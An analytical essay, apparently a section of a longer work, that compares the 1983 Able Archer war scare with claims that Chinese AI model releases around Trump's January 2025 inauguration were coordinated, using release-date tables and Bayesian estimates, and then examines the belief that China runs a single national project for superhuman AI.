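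The Archive has answers to some of this. By the autumn of 1983 Andropov was leading the Soviet Union from a hospital bed, so important discussions might have left no trace in Politburo minutes, though his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. Soviet officials usually called the exercise Autumn Forge, so it means little that many did not remember the name Able Archer. Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, did not recognize the name but called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. In November 1983 the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment. But *Pravda* was the party's newspaper, and a minister campaigning against American missiles would have had reason to write this whether or not he believed it.

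Both sides draw on the same witness, Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces who remembered going on combat alert during the exercise. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was not planning a nuclear attack. In the Archive's version of the interview, he adds that they could not completely rule one out. A careful officer would have thought roughly the same on any day of the Cold War, so his account does not settle whether November 1983 was unusual.

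Miles's best argument about the Soviet alert is that it ended on 9 November, the day the script turned to nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. This fits less neatly with American records, in which most Soviet planes were still grounded on 10 November. The alert began on 2 November. Barrass had dated the exercise from the same day, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrected this using an Air Force report, and Jones dates the exercise from 7 to 11 November. If Jones is right, Soviet units went on alert several days before it started, which suggests that they were following a prepared response to the whole autumn series of exercises rather than reacting to something alarming in Able Archer itself.

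The alert is the best-supported part of the story because American agencies detected it independently of Gordievsky, who knew nothing about it. But it could have reflected fear, ordinary caution or a wish to show strength, and there is little evidence that Soviet leaders nearly ordered a strike.

The PFIAB's method also has a weakness. The board conceded that some unusual Soviet actions had harmless explanations, but chose to treat them all as a pattern showing that the fear was real. The KGB had interpreted Western actions in much the same way. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency thought instead that the Soviet measures came mainly from instability at the top, where three leaders died between 1982 and 1985. In 1989 two CIA officials suggested that Andropov might have exaggerated the threat to win the army's support for his rise to power. Gordievsky himself had wondered whether RYAN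 was partly an internal political maneuver. Some people probably believed in the threat while others found it useful, as with the Soviet biological weapons program.

### The Americans who saw only propaganda

At first, American analysts hardly considered that the Soviet fear of war might be genuine. In a December 1983 paper, the CIA said that Moscow was playing up the danger of war to stop the new missiles, divide NATO and put pressure on Washington. In a May 1984 Special National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies said they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. They repeated this almost word for word in August.

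Those who saw the Soviet fear as propaganda were partly right, because there was a propaganda campaign. In August 1983 Andropov told the Politburo to use every available means to obstruct the missiles, including "diplomatic propaganda actions." But Soviet leaders could have exaggerated a fear they also felt, so evidence of the campaign did not show that the fear was false.

American analysts missed the danger in Soviet preparations partly because they read too much calculation into Soviet words. They treated expressions of alarm in speeches, newspapers and reports from human sources as parts of one campaign. They had earlier described Kremlin policy as the product of careful calculation rather than sudden fear or anger, yet in the May 1984 estimate they admitted that they had inadequate information about the leaders' state of mind. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found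 it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. His reaction is an example of Jervis's Hypothesis 12, that people who mean no harm assume everyone else knows it.

In the spring of 1984 the British Foreign Office warned the State Department that something was wrong. The American official who prepared the briefing on the subject said he had designed it to "discourage the British." Others in Washington suspected that the British were using the episode to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles.

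There was better evidence at the time. In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum listing unusual Soviet behavior. The army had not sent trucks to help with the harvest, and factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks. Casey pointed out that these measures were far more expensive than bluster should be, which made Soviet expressions of fear more believable. A country preparing to attack would take the same measures, but they counted against the view that the fear was pure propaganda. According to the National Security Archive (2013), two officials wrote to Casey the next day suggesting that he play the memorandum down.

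KGB headquarters had also sent its instructions in secret. In 1985 American agencies strongly doubted that the Soviets had meant the instructions to leak, since Moscow could not have controlled when or how they did. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, found that American analysts had understated Moscow's fear of a first strike (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

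The PFIAB mainly criticized how the agencies had reached their conclusion. The board said they should have set out three explanations (propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear) and estimated how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The board accepted that in 1984 a reasonable analyst might have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely. But if the fear was real and American commanders ignored it, a provocative exercise could have helped start a war. Mistaking propaganda for fear would mostly have led to more careful exercises.

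### What Reagan made of it

Reagan was more open to the idea of Soviet fear than many of his analysts. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. In June 1984 he wrote that there was good reason to think they were plotting against the United States, but "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat," and that he wanted to ask them face to face. Casey's memorandum came five days later, and Reagan called it "really scary."

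The evidence that the war scare turned Reagan toward negotiation is mixed. In 1988 McFarlane said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. If so, neither Gordievsky's reports nor the wider scare changed the policy, and Reagan had long intended to take a step like his conciliatory speech of January 1984. But McFarlane is an unreliable witness. He told the PFIAB that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer while in office, then said in 2009 that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia the week of the exercise. Reagan's diary is better evidence of his thinking, but it does not mention the exercise by name. Reagan finally met a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in November 1985.

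## DeepSeek and the Chinese model releases of January 2025

When Chinese companies released several AI models around the start of Donald Trump's second term in January 2025, some American and British commentators saw the releases as parts of a single plan. In 1983 an analyst in Moscow could similarly fit several unrelated Western events into one plan of attack, though much more was at stake then.

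Most of the attention went to R1, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek said it performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had fully released a month earlier. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

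No one has published internal records of how the Chinese companies chose their release dates, but the dates are public and rule out one of the claims commentators made.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The outgoing Biden administration publishes a plan to cap exports of advanced chips |
| 14 January | MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, releases the MiniMax-01 models |
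| 20 January, about noon in Beijing | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 20 January, just over an hour later | Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launches Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model |
| 20 January, afternoon in Beijing | Liang speaks at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang |
| 20 January, noon in Washington | Trump takes office |
| 21 January | Tencent releases Hunyuan3D 2.0, which makes 3D images; Trump presents Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure in the United States |
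| 27 January | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5-VL, which analyzes images and text; American technology shares fall sharply |
| 29 January | Lunar New Year |

Some accounts give a later date for Kimi k1.5. *LLM Timeline*, an online list of model releases, puts it on 22 January. But Zheng (2025), in *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*, reported that it came out on 20 January, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) covered it on the 21st.

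DeepSeek released R1 at about 11 p.m. on 19 January in Washington, about 13 hours before Trump took the oath. Both events are dated 20 January only because each is recorded in local time, and Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter.

### Who saw a plan

Lim (2025) reported in the Fortune article *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* that the companies might have been releasing their best work before the holiday, but that analysts saw "coordinated psyops to counter U.S. announcements from the past week." Psyops (psychological operations) are attempts to influence an opponent's morale or decisions. Lim was referring mainly to the Stargate announcement.

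Lim did not say which analyst had used the phrase, and the two he named were less definite about coordination. Ray Wang of Constellation Research called DeepSeek's work "obviously a psyops," but his reason was technical. He argued that nobody could reach human-level AI by reverse engineering for efficiency. Wang also suggested that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese firms to find cheaper methods, which would not require a plan. Deepika Giri of IDC, a market research firm, said it was "hard to say" whether the firms had timed their releases for the New Year, but thought China needed to reinforce its position after Stargate. The headline attributed the psyops theory to analysts in general.

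In *DeepSeek has blown the AI competition wide open*, a column in The Independent, Sheffield wrote that the release of R1 on inauguration day "cannot have been a coincidence" and that China's leaders must have known the uproar it would cause. In the same column, Sheffield described DeepSeek as a small, self-funded company.

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, was a little more cautious. In *AI's Sputnik Moment* (2025), he wrote that the timing "appears to be a calculated move" to shake confidence in American AI and raise doubts about export controls.

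Palmer Luckey, who founded the American weapons company Anduril, disputed the widely reported claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $5 million. In a post reproduced by The Current (2025), he called the number "bogus" and said a Chinese hedge fund was pushing it to slow American investment and profit from bets against companies such as Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. He also accused the fund of trying to hide that it had evaded sanctions. In a television interview covered by Fox Business' *Tech mogul doubts DeepSeek claims, says US media fell for 'CCP propaganda'*, he accused American reporters of repeating DeepSeek's claims "mindlessly."

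These four commentators agreed that someone had a plan, but they disagreed about whose plan it was and what it was for. Sheffield attributed it to the Chinese leadership, while Luckey attributed it to a fund trying to make money. One of them could be right while the others were wrong, so their suspicions don't count as four pieces of evidence for the same claim.

### Checking the claims against the dates

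R1 cannot have been a reply to the Stargate announcement, because DeepSeek released it more than a day earlier. MiniMax-01 came out a week before Stargate. Tencent's release was probably earlier too, because it came on 21 January in China, and that day ended in Beijing at 11 a.m. Washington time. Of the language and image models that Lim listed, only Qwen2.5-VL clearly came out after the announcement. Chinese officials could in principle have learned of Stargate in advance, but neither Lim nor the analysts he quoted suggested this.

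The inauguration is a better candidate, since everyone had known the date for years. But 20 January was a poor day to attack American confidence. It was a public holiday in the United States, so the stock market was closed, and the inauguration would fill the news. The market fell a week after the release. According to TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek hysteria and Palmer Luckey's theory* (2025), a summary of a talk show, daily posts about DeepSeek on X rose from 35,000 to nearly a million between 24 and 27 January. If Chinese leaders had known what would happen, as Sheffield thought, they would have foreseen something that professional investors missed for several days after the release. The slow reaction is no evidence against a plan with a more modest aim, such as a private joke at Trump's expense or a symbolic show of strength.

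Luckey was partly right about the $5 million. DeepSeek had published the figure in December 2024, in its report on V3, the model it built before R1. The company had used 2,048 Nvidia chips for 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). DeepSeek said the figure covered the training run for V3 and left out "prior research and ablation experiments" (Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*). In an ablation experiment, researchers remove part of a system to see how much it matters. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited an estimate that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster.

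Anyone who thought $5 million was the whole cost of building DeepSeek's models was badly misled. But a fund that wanted to mislead investors would have had little reason to state alongside the figure that it didn't cover everything. It would also have had to wait about a month for investors to react.

The talk show's hosts thought the scheme could have made money, since a $1 billion bet against Nvidia might have earned $150 million. This gives the fund a motive but doesn't show that it placed the bet. The hosts also pointed out that ordinary momentum can carry an app up the charts, and that too many unconnected people were promoting DeepSeek for one fund to have organized them. Some disliked OpenAI, some supported open models, and some just liked getting a good chatbot for free. The summary calls Luckey's theory unproven. Trading records could settle whether it is true, but they could not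 settle the claims about Beijing's intentions.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese government

The best evidence of a link between R1 and the government is that Liang spoke at a symposium hosted by the premier on the afternoon of the model's release. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he had the company release the model around noon and then left immediately for Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. He was one of nine speakers at the symposium.

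The symposium was held to help draft the Government Work Report, a policy statement that the premier presents each March. The other speakers included two bankers, two robotics experts, a deputy director of the national library and a champion gymnast. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* describes the same kind of event a year later, attended by the founder of MiniMax. Officials use these meetings to collect comments, and they would be an unlikely place to run a campaign against the United States.

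Yam and Syut (2025) argued in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, written for the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, that ties to Beijing could explain the company's rapid progress. They cited Liang's meeting with the premier, but an invitation in January 2025 cannot explain research that the company had already finished.

Other reports suggest that officials noticed DeepSeek late. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* says the company had "flown under the radar domestically" until then. A Business Recorder article describes Liang as keeping an extremely low profile before the symposium, apart from two interviews with a Chinese outlet. Still, somebody in the government must have chosen him for the symposium before R1 came out, perhaps because V3 had impressed people in December. So senior officials knew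 of the company at least a little earlier than the public reaction to R1 suggests.

The symposium is another possible explanation for the date. Liang was due to address Premier Li Qiang, which gave him a good reason to release his best product that day. If he chose 20 January to impress a politician, he was at least as likely to have had Li in mind as Trump.

After R1 became famous, the government publicly embraced DeepSeek. In February 2025 Liang attended a symposium that President Xi Jinping held for private entrepreneurs, alongside the heads of Tencent and other large companies (Fortune (2025)). Such support would be natural whether the government had helped plan the release or had only recognized DeepSeek's success afterward.

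None of this rules out a private instruction from officials about the release date. A phone call suggesting a date would leave no public record, and the Soviet drug organization Biopreparat also looked civilian from outside. Chinese companies have to obey the government on censorship and security, as Burnham noted, so DeepSeek could hardly have refused a request. But that is true of every Chinese company at any time, so it is no reason to think officials requested this date.

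### The holiday and the competition

Chinese workers usually take at least a week off at Lunar New Year, so a company that doesn't release a product before the holiday may have to wait until February. People also have time during the holiday to try new apps. Both are good reasons to hurry a product out in January.

Chinese model releases also clustered before Lunar New Year in 2026, a year without a US inauguration, as would be expected if the holiday affects their timing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* reported that MiniMax and Zhipu AI were preparing major updates for the two weeks before the break. Asia Society's *China 5* also described companies competing for customers during the holiday, with Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba giving away billions of yuan to users of their apps.

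The rush of Chinese model releases around the 2026 Spring Festival is weaker evidence than it seems that DeepSeek's timing in January 2025 was ordinary, because DeepSeek's success may have helped create the habit of releasing models then. The Standard's *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* reports that companies hoped to steal attention from DeepSeek's next model, or at least not be caught off guard again. Releases before the 2023 and 2024 holidays would be better evidence.

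The holiday also doesn't explain why Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max, its most capable model, on or just before Lunar New Year's Day. 德闻 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle, called the timing unusual because most people in China were at home with their families, and thought it showed how much pressure DeepSeek was putting on its domestic rivals. A company trying only to finish before the holiday would have released the model a few days earlier or waited until February.

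Competition also helps explain why similar models were ready at about the same time. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1, and Chinese laboratories were trying to build their own versions. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *The latest open artifacts (#6)*, describe R1 as the full version of r1-lite, which DeepSeek had already shown. Alibaba had also released a preview of a reasoning model before R1. Before the stock market reacted, Geopolitechs predicted that one or two more Chinese teams would soon have their own equivalent of o1.

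DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 came out an hour apart, which looks like the best evidence of coordination but fits the psyops theory poorly. A planner who wanted to impress Americans would probably not have released two similar models in the same afternoon, because one would overshadow the other, as R1 did. Moonshot could have had its model ready and published it when it saw DeepSeek's, or both companies could have picked the same Monday by chance. It is also possible that someone timed the releases together to show that China had more than one such model.

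### How much the date is worth

The chance of a coincidence depends on how often Chinese companies release models. Suppose they do so independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a day. Under the Poisson formula that Clarke used for the flying bombs, the chance of no releases in a window of w days is e^(−λw), so the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−λw)

*LLM Timeline* lists 16 dated launches by 11 Chinese developers in January 2025, counting different versions of the same model once, or about 0.53 a day over 30 days. At that rate, the expected number of launches in a three-day window around the inauguration is 1.6, and the chance of at least one is 80 percent under a Poisson model.

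Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that somebody in China timed a release for the inauguration. Assume also that such a plan would guarantee a release in the window, which is generous to the theory because products are often late. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.80, or 1.25. Multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053, by 1.25 gives 0.066, so the release date raises the analyst's estimate by about one percentage point, to 6 percent.

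The result depends heavily on what counts as a release.

| Releases counted | Number in the month | Chance of at least one in the three days without a plan | Probability of a plan, starting from 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese launches in the list | 16 | 80% | 6% |
| MiniMax-01, R1, Kimi k1.5, Doubao-1.5-pro (from ByteDance) and Qwen2.5-Max | 5 | 39% | 12% |
| R1 only | 1 | 10% | 36% |

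Although Sheffield and Burnham were writing about R1, the last row is the wrong one to use, because they noticed the date only after R1 had become famous. If Kimi k1.5 had caused the panic instead, a columnist could have made the same remark about it. The choice of event was just as flexible. A release on 13 or 14 January could have looked like a reply to the new chip rules, and one on the 22nd like a reply to Stargate. Burnham said the release coincided with Trump's first week in office, which is a seven-day window. With 16 launches in the month, the chance of at least one in a given week is 98 percent, so a release in that week is almost no evidence that the timing was deliberate.

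Even for R1 alone, 36 percent is too high, because the calculation assumes that DeepSeek was equally likely to choose any day in the month. If it meant to release R1 in the two weeks before the holiday, the chance of landing in the three-day window by luck was 3 in 14, or 21 percent, and the updated probability is about 20 percent. Liang's appointment with the premier made that Monday even more likely, which lowers the figure further, but an exact number would require knowing how much the appointment mattered.

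The count of 16 has two possible problems. The list leaves out some models and includes a few minor ones, such as a small Alibaba model for searching text. And if the government did organize a burst of releases in January, using January to measure the normal rate would hide it. But the same list has about twenty Chinese launches with exact dates in February 2025, even though the holiday took up the start of that month and there was no inauguration, so January was not unusually busy.

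Chinese launches were no more frequent around the inauguration than a week earlier. The list shows five between 20 and 22 January and five between 13 and 15 January. Both periods ran from Monday to Wednesday, which may just mean that companies like to launch products early in the week.

Some analysts would reasonably start higher than 5 percent. An analyst who put the chance of a plan at 20 percent before looking at the calendar should raise it to about 24 percent after taking all 16 launches into account. Most of that suspicion comes from what the analyst already believed about China, and the analyst should defend it on those grounds instead of citing the date.

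### The phone that came out during a visit

In other cases, the timing can be much better evidence of strategy. In late August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, the Chinese phone and telecommunications equipment maker Huawei put a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, on sale without the usual publicity. It contained an advanced chip made in China, of a kind that export controls run by Raimondo's department were supposed to keep from Huawei.

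Huawei launches far fewer flagship phones than Chinese companies launch AI models. If it launches two a year on random dates, the chance that one falls within a four-day visit is about 2 percent, and the likelihood ratio for deliberate timing is about 46. An analyst who starts with a 5 percent probability that the timing was deliberate should end at about 71 percent.

That figure needs some of the same corrections as the R1 estimate. Antony Blinken, Janet Yellen and John Kerry also visited China that summer, and a launch during any of those trips could have looked deliberately timed. Counting all four visits, which covered about 14 days, raises the chance of a coincidence to 7 percent and lowers the updated probability to about 42 percent. Huawei also had a commercial reason to launch then, because Apple was about to announce a new iPhone. But Raimondo was the official most closely connected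 with the chip in the phone, and the sudden sale without a launch event is easier to explain if the date mattered to Huawei.

It's reasonable to suspect that someone timed the Mate 60 Pro's release for Raimondo's visit, and an analyst who dismissed the idea as paranoia might well have missed a real plan. It's unclear from the timing whether Huawei chose the date itself or the government asked for it.

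### How markets and officials reacted

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent and the Nasdaq fell by 3 percent. GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* puts Nvidia's loss in market value at $589 billion, a record for a single day. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more chips, and R1 seemed to show that a company could manage with far fewer. They were reacting to the model's price and quality, not to the date of its release.

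By the next morning, markets were "looking up" and analysts at four financial firms were skeptical of DeepSeek's claims (Fortune, 2025).

On the Monday evening, Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry but also a "positive," because it might make AI cheaper. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reports that Sacks took R1 as proof that the race would be very competitive. Sacks also used it to defend Trump's decision to cancel Joe Biden's rules on AI safety, arguing that they had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Sacks did misjudge China, but his mistake was to underestimate its constraints rather than to imagine a coordinated plan.

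Sacks then told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their outputs. OpenAI suggested the same, though neither had disclosed specific evidence at that point (Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*). The accusation concerned how DeepSeek had built the model, so the model's release date had no bearing on how serious it was.

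Trump also threatened that Monday to put tariffs of up to 100 percent on chips from Taiwan. He wanted to bring chip factories to the United States, but the tariffs would have made Stargate's data centers more expensive. Robert Trager, an AI governance specialist at Oxford, told Meyer that the two policies were "in clear tension." An analyst in Beijing that week would have had trouble fitting both into a single American strategy.

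Most of the experts Meyer consulted expected the United States to respond with more money and continued export controls. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, predicted more federal spending on AI research and infrastructure. Trager expected the controls on powerful chips to stay, particularly since DeepSeek had admitted that its main difficulty was getting them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the controls could take another year or two to have their full effect, and estimated that they had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent. These arguments were about what Chinese companies could do and did not depend on when DeepSeek released R1.

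Burnham went furthest in linking the timing to policy. He wrote that R1 looked like a calculated attempt to weaken support for export controls, and recommended that the Trump administration tighten them by finalizing Biden's plan of 13 January. He also had ordinary reasons for tightening them, including China's military ambitions. The administration withdrew the plan in May 2025.

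## The belief that China has one national project for superhuman AI

By January 2025, when DeepSeek's release date led some commentators to suspect a plan, some people in Washington already believed that the Chinese state was running a single national effort to beat the United States to AI more capable than any human. Researchers usually call AI that can match people at nearly all mental work artificial general intelligence (AGI), and AI that far surpasses them superintelligence.

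The belief merges four claims: that the Chinese state has goals for AI, that it funds the sector, that it can command companies, and that it runs one project to reach superhuman AI first. The first three could be true without the fourth, so evidence for them is only weak evidence that the project exists.

### Readings of the 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

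Some American writers have taken the 2030 goal as a bid for supremacy. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, writes in its *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* that the Communist Party seeks to overtake the United States and intends to lead the world by 2030 through "military-civil fusion," the sharing of technology between the armed forces and civilian industry.

Parts of the plan support this belief. Its drafters wanted China to gain a "first-mover advantage" and to develop AI that could help with military command. They also praised the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings," which sounds much like a national project.

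But another of the plan's basic principles is "Market-Dominant," under which companies choose their own technical approach and lead in setting standards for commercial products. The targets for 2030 are mostly economic, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion at the time. The plan encourages Chinese AI companies to buy foreign firms and foreign companies to open laboratories in China, which would make little sense in a secret race. Many of its pages cover uses such as medical care, food safety and disaster warnings.

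Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, also point out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets in the plan, and that the bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion." Someone reading the plan today, after Chinese companies have succeeded, could easily conclude that it caused their success.

The drafters justified the plan partly by writing that the major developed countries were treating AI as a "major strategy" for competitiveness and security. So Chinese officials were also attributing strategy to other governments.

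The plan also predates ChatGPT by more than five years, so it can't show whether Chinese leaders have since privately decided to pursue a national project for superhuman AI.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. It is bipartisan, and a Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing, according to *The China Commission's Report*, ChinaTalk's interview with commissioner Mike Kuiken.

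The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret under government control. The Commission wanted a looser arrangement, in which the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies and give AI equipment the highest priority rating for defense orders. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

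USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter that accompanies the recommendation, presents the evidence. The Commission had good grounds for saying that China treats technology as a state priority. It cited the project that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964, the national research programs of the 1980s and 1990s, and the Made in China 2025 policy, which set market-share targets for Chinese products. It also described how Xi Jinping had tightened the Party's control over a research system that had earlier left room for private efforts and local experiments. But it called the results of state support mixed.

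On AI models, the Commission wrote that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts." The word "ostensibly" suggests that the companies are fronts for the state. But "numerous" efforts are not a single project, and the chapter's key findings do not include a Chinese program aimed at AGI. The report, which is almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends that the United States race to develop it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, nonetheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI."

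If the Commission had looked hard for a Chinese AGI program and found none, that would be fairly good evidence against one, but it's unclear how hard it looked. It may have had no reason to separate AGI from the rest of AI until it wrote the recommendation. As a group, its members also had little direct contact with China. Their visit to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026 was the Commission's first official travel to China since 2019, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026).

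Kuiken gave a different argument in Axios' *U.S.-China Commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. This argument doesn't require a Chinese national project. If whoever builds AGI first gains an enormous advantage, a country might want to hurry even if its rivals were a handful of competing companies. But the argument depends on how large and lasting that advantage would be, which the Commission didn't establish either.

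The Commission's later work describes something quite different from a secret race. In November 2025 it asked Congress for a major initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology (Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025)). In March 2026 a research working group found that China had gone "all in on an open-source approach" (USCC's *Two Loops* (2026)). The group worried that Chinese factories using open models would generate industrial data that competitors lacked, and that limits on training chips might not prevent this.

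### Forecasts of a centralized effort

Some of the most vivid accounts of a Chinese national project are forecasts. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China could become a formidable competitor "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] mobilizes" for AGI (quoted in Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). His wording implied that the party had not yet mobilized.

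*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a project in detail. In it, China's leader commits to a huge AI effort in mid-2026 because the country's companies are falling behind. The best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by a fictional company called DeepCent, and most new chips go to one giant site beside a nuclear power plant.

The forecasters inferred this from incentives. Chinese companies have too few advanced chips, and each wastes some of them repeating work the others have done. A government that wanted to catch up could pool the chips and the researchers, and the Chinese government has more power than most governments to force companies to cooperate. This is a reasonable argument that centralization could happen, but it isn't evidence that it has. The scenario's date for centralization has now passed without any public sign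 of a merger.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the best-known case against this belief in his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He describes a strong version of the race story, which assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely, so the winner could dominate the world for good. He accepts that AI might plausibly reach such a point.

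In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote one writer who disputes that China is already racing toward superhuman AI and concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They largely agree. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls at the level of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China, at least in public, is talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that some of the people who tell the story probably believe it while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

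American companies have an obvious interest in claiming that China has one national project for superhuman AI, because a race with China is a good argument against regulation and for public money. But the source of a claim is weak evidence about whether it is true. Western governments made nearly all the public claims about Soviet biological weapons in the 1980s, and they were right. If China had a secret AGI project, Chinese officials would be very unlikely to publicize it.

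The number of sources describing a Chinese race to superintelligence can be a poor measure of the evidence for it. A congressional commission, several technology executives and newspaper columnists may all describe such a race, but if they learned of it from one another, their agreement adds little to the original source's evidence.

### What the Chinese state wants

The Chinese government publishes its goals for AI, but it is harder to tell whether superhuman AI is one of them.

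Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI." He said they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, education, science and government services. The 2017 plan and the more recent AI Plus initiative share this aim. Policymakers also care about robots because China can use its existing factories and electronics suppliers to build them. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

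The current five-year plan (2026 to 2030) fits Chan's description. He reports that it makes AI in physical machines a major priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, especially on chips. This urgent wording shows that Chinese leaders badly want to stop depending on foreign suppliers, but they would want that whether their aim was superintelligence or better factories.

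Since 2025 Chinese companies have talked more openly about superhuman AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said early that year that AGI was now the company's main objective, and in September he described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI. DeepSeek also says it wants AGI. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some people in the United States had noticed.

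The ambitions of Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, count against any claim that the Chinese are simply uninterested in superhuman AI, but they are evidence about companies, not the government. OpenAI announced similar aims years before the American government took them up. Attributing Wu's ambitions to Xi would be a mistake like the one Heuer warned about, in which analysts read too much into one official's remarks. Wu's ambitions are still important, because Alibaba is large enough to matter without a state project behind it.

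Chan relies on published policies and on what companies are visibly doing, but a leadership that had decided to pursue superintelligence would not have to announce it. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to think Beijing hasn't decided to, because they expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Policymakers' views could change quickly, so a judgment about Beijing's goals from early 2025 may already be out of date.

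### What the state pays for

The Chinese state spends heavily on technology, most clearly on chips. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build a supply chain that foreign governments can't cut off. China set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. According to Chan, the effort became much more intense after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its main chipmaker, and again after the Biden administration restricted advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. The government supports companies that make chipmaking tools, and Huawei coordinates many of the factories and suppliers. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that state funds were also increasing their support for Hua Hong, a large Chinese chipmaker, in October 2026. That money was for older kinds of chips, which are of little use for training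 the largest models.

China therefore has something like a Manhattan Project in chips. A state would need such a program whether it wanted to reach superintelligence first or to help its car factories and phone companies survive the next round of sanctions.

China also has a $138 billion state-backed venture capital fund, whose main targets include robots and other AI-driven machines. There is much less evidence of state money behind the most advanced language models. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's early work. In October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, and the backer Peng names is Tencent, a private company.

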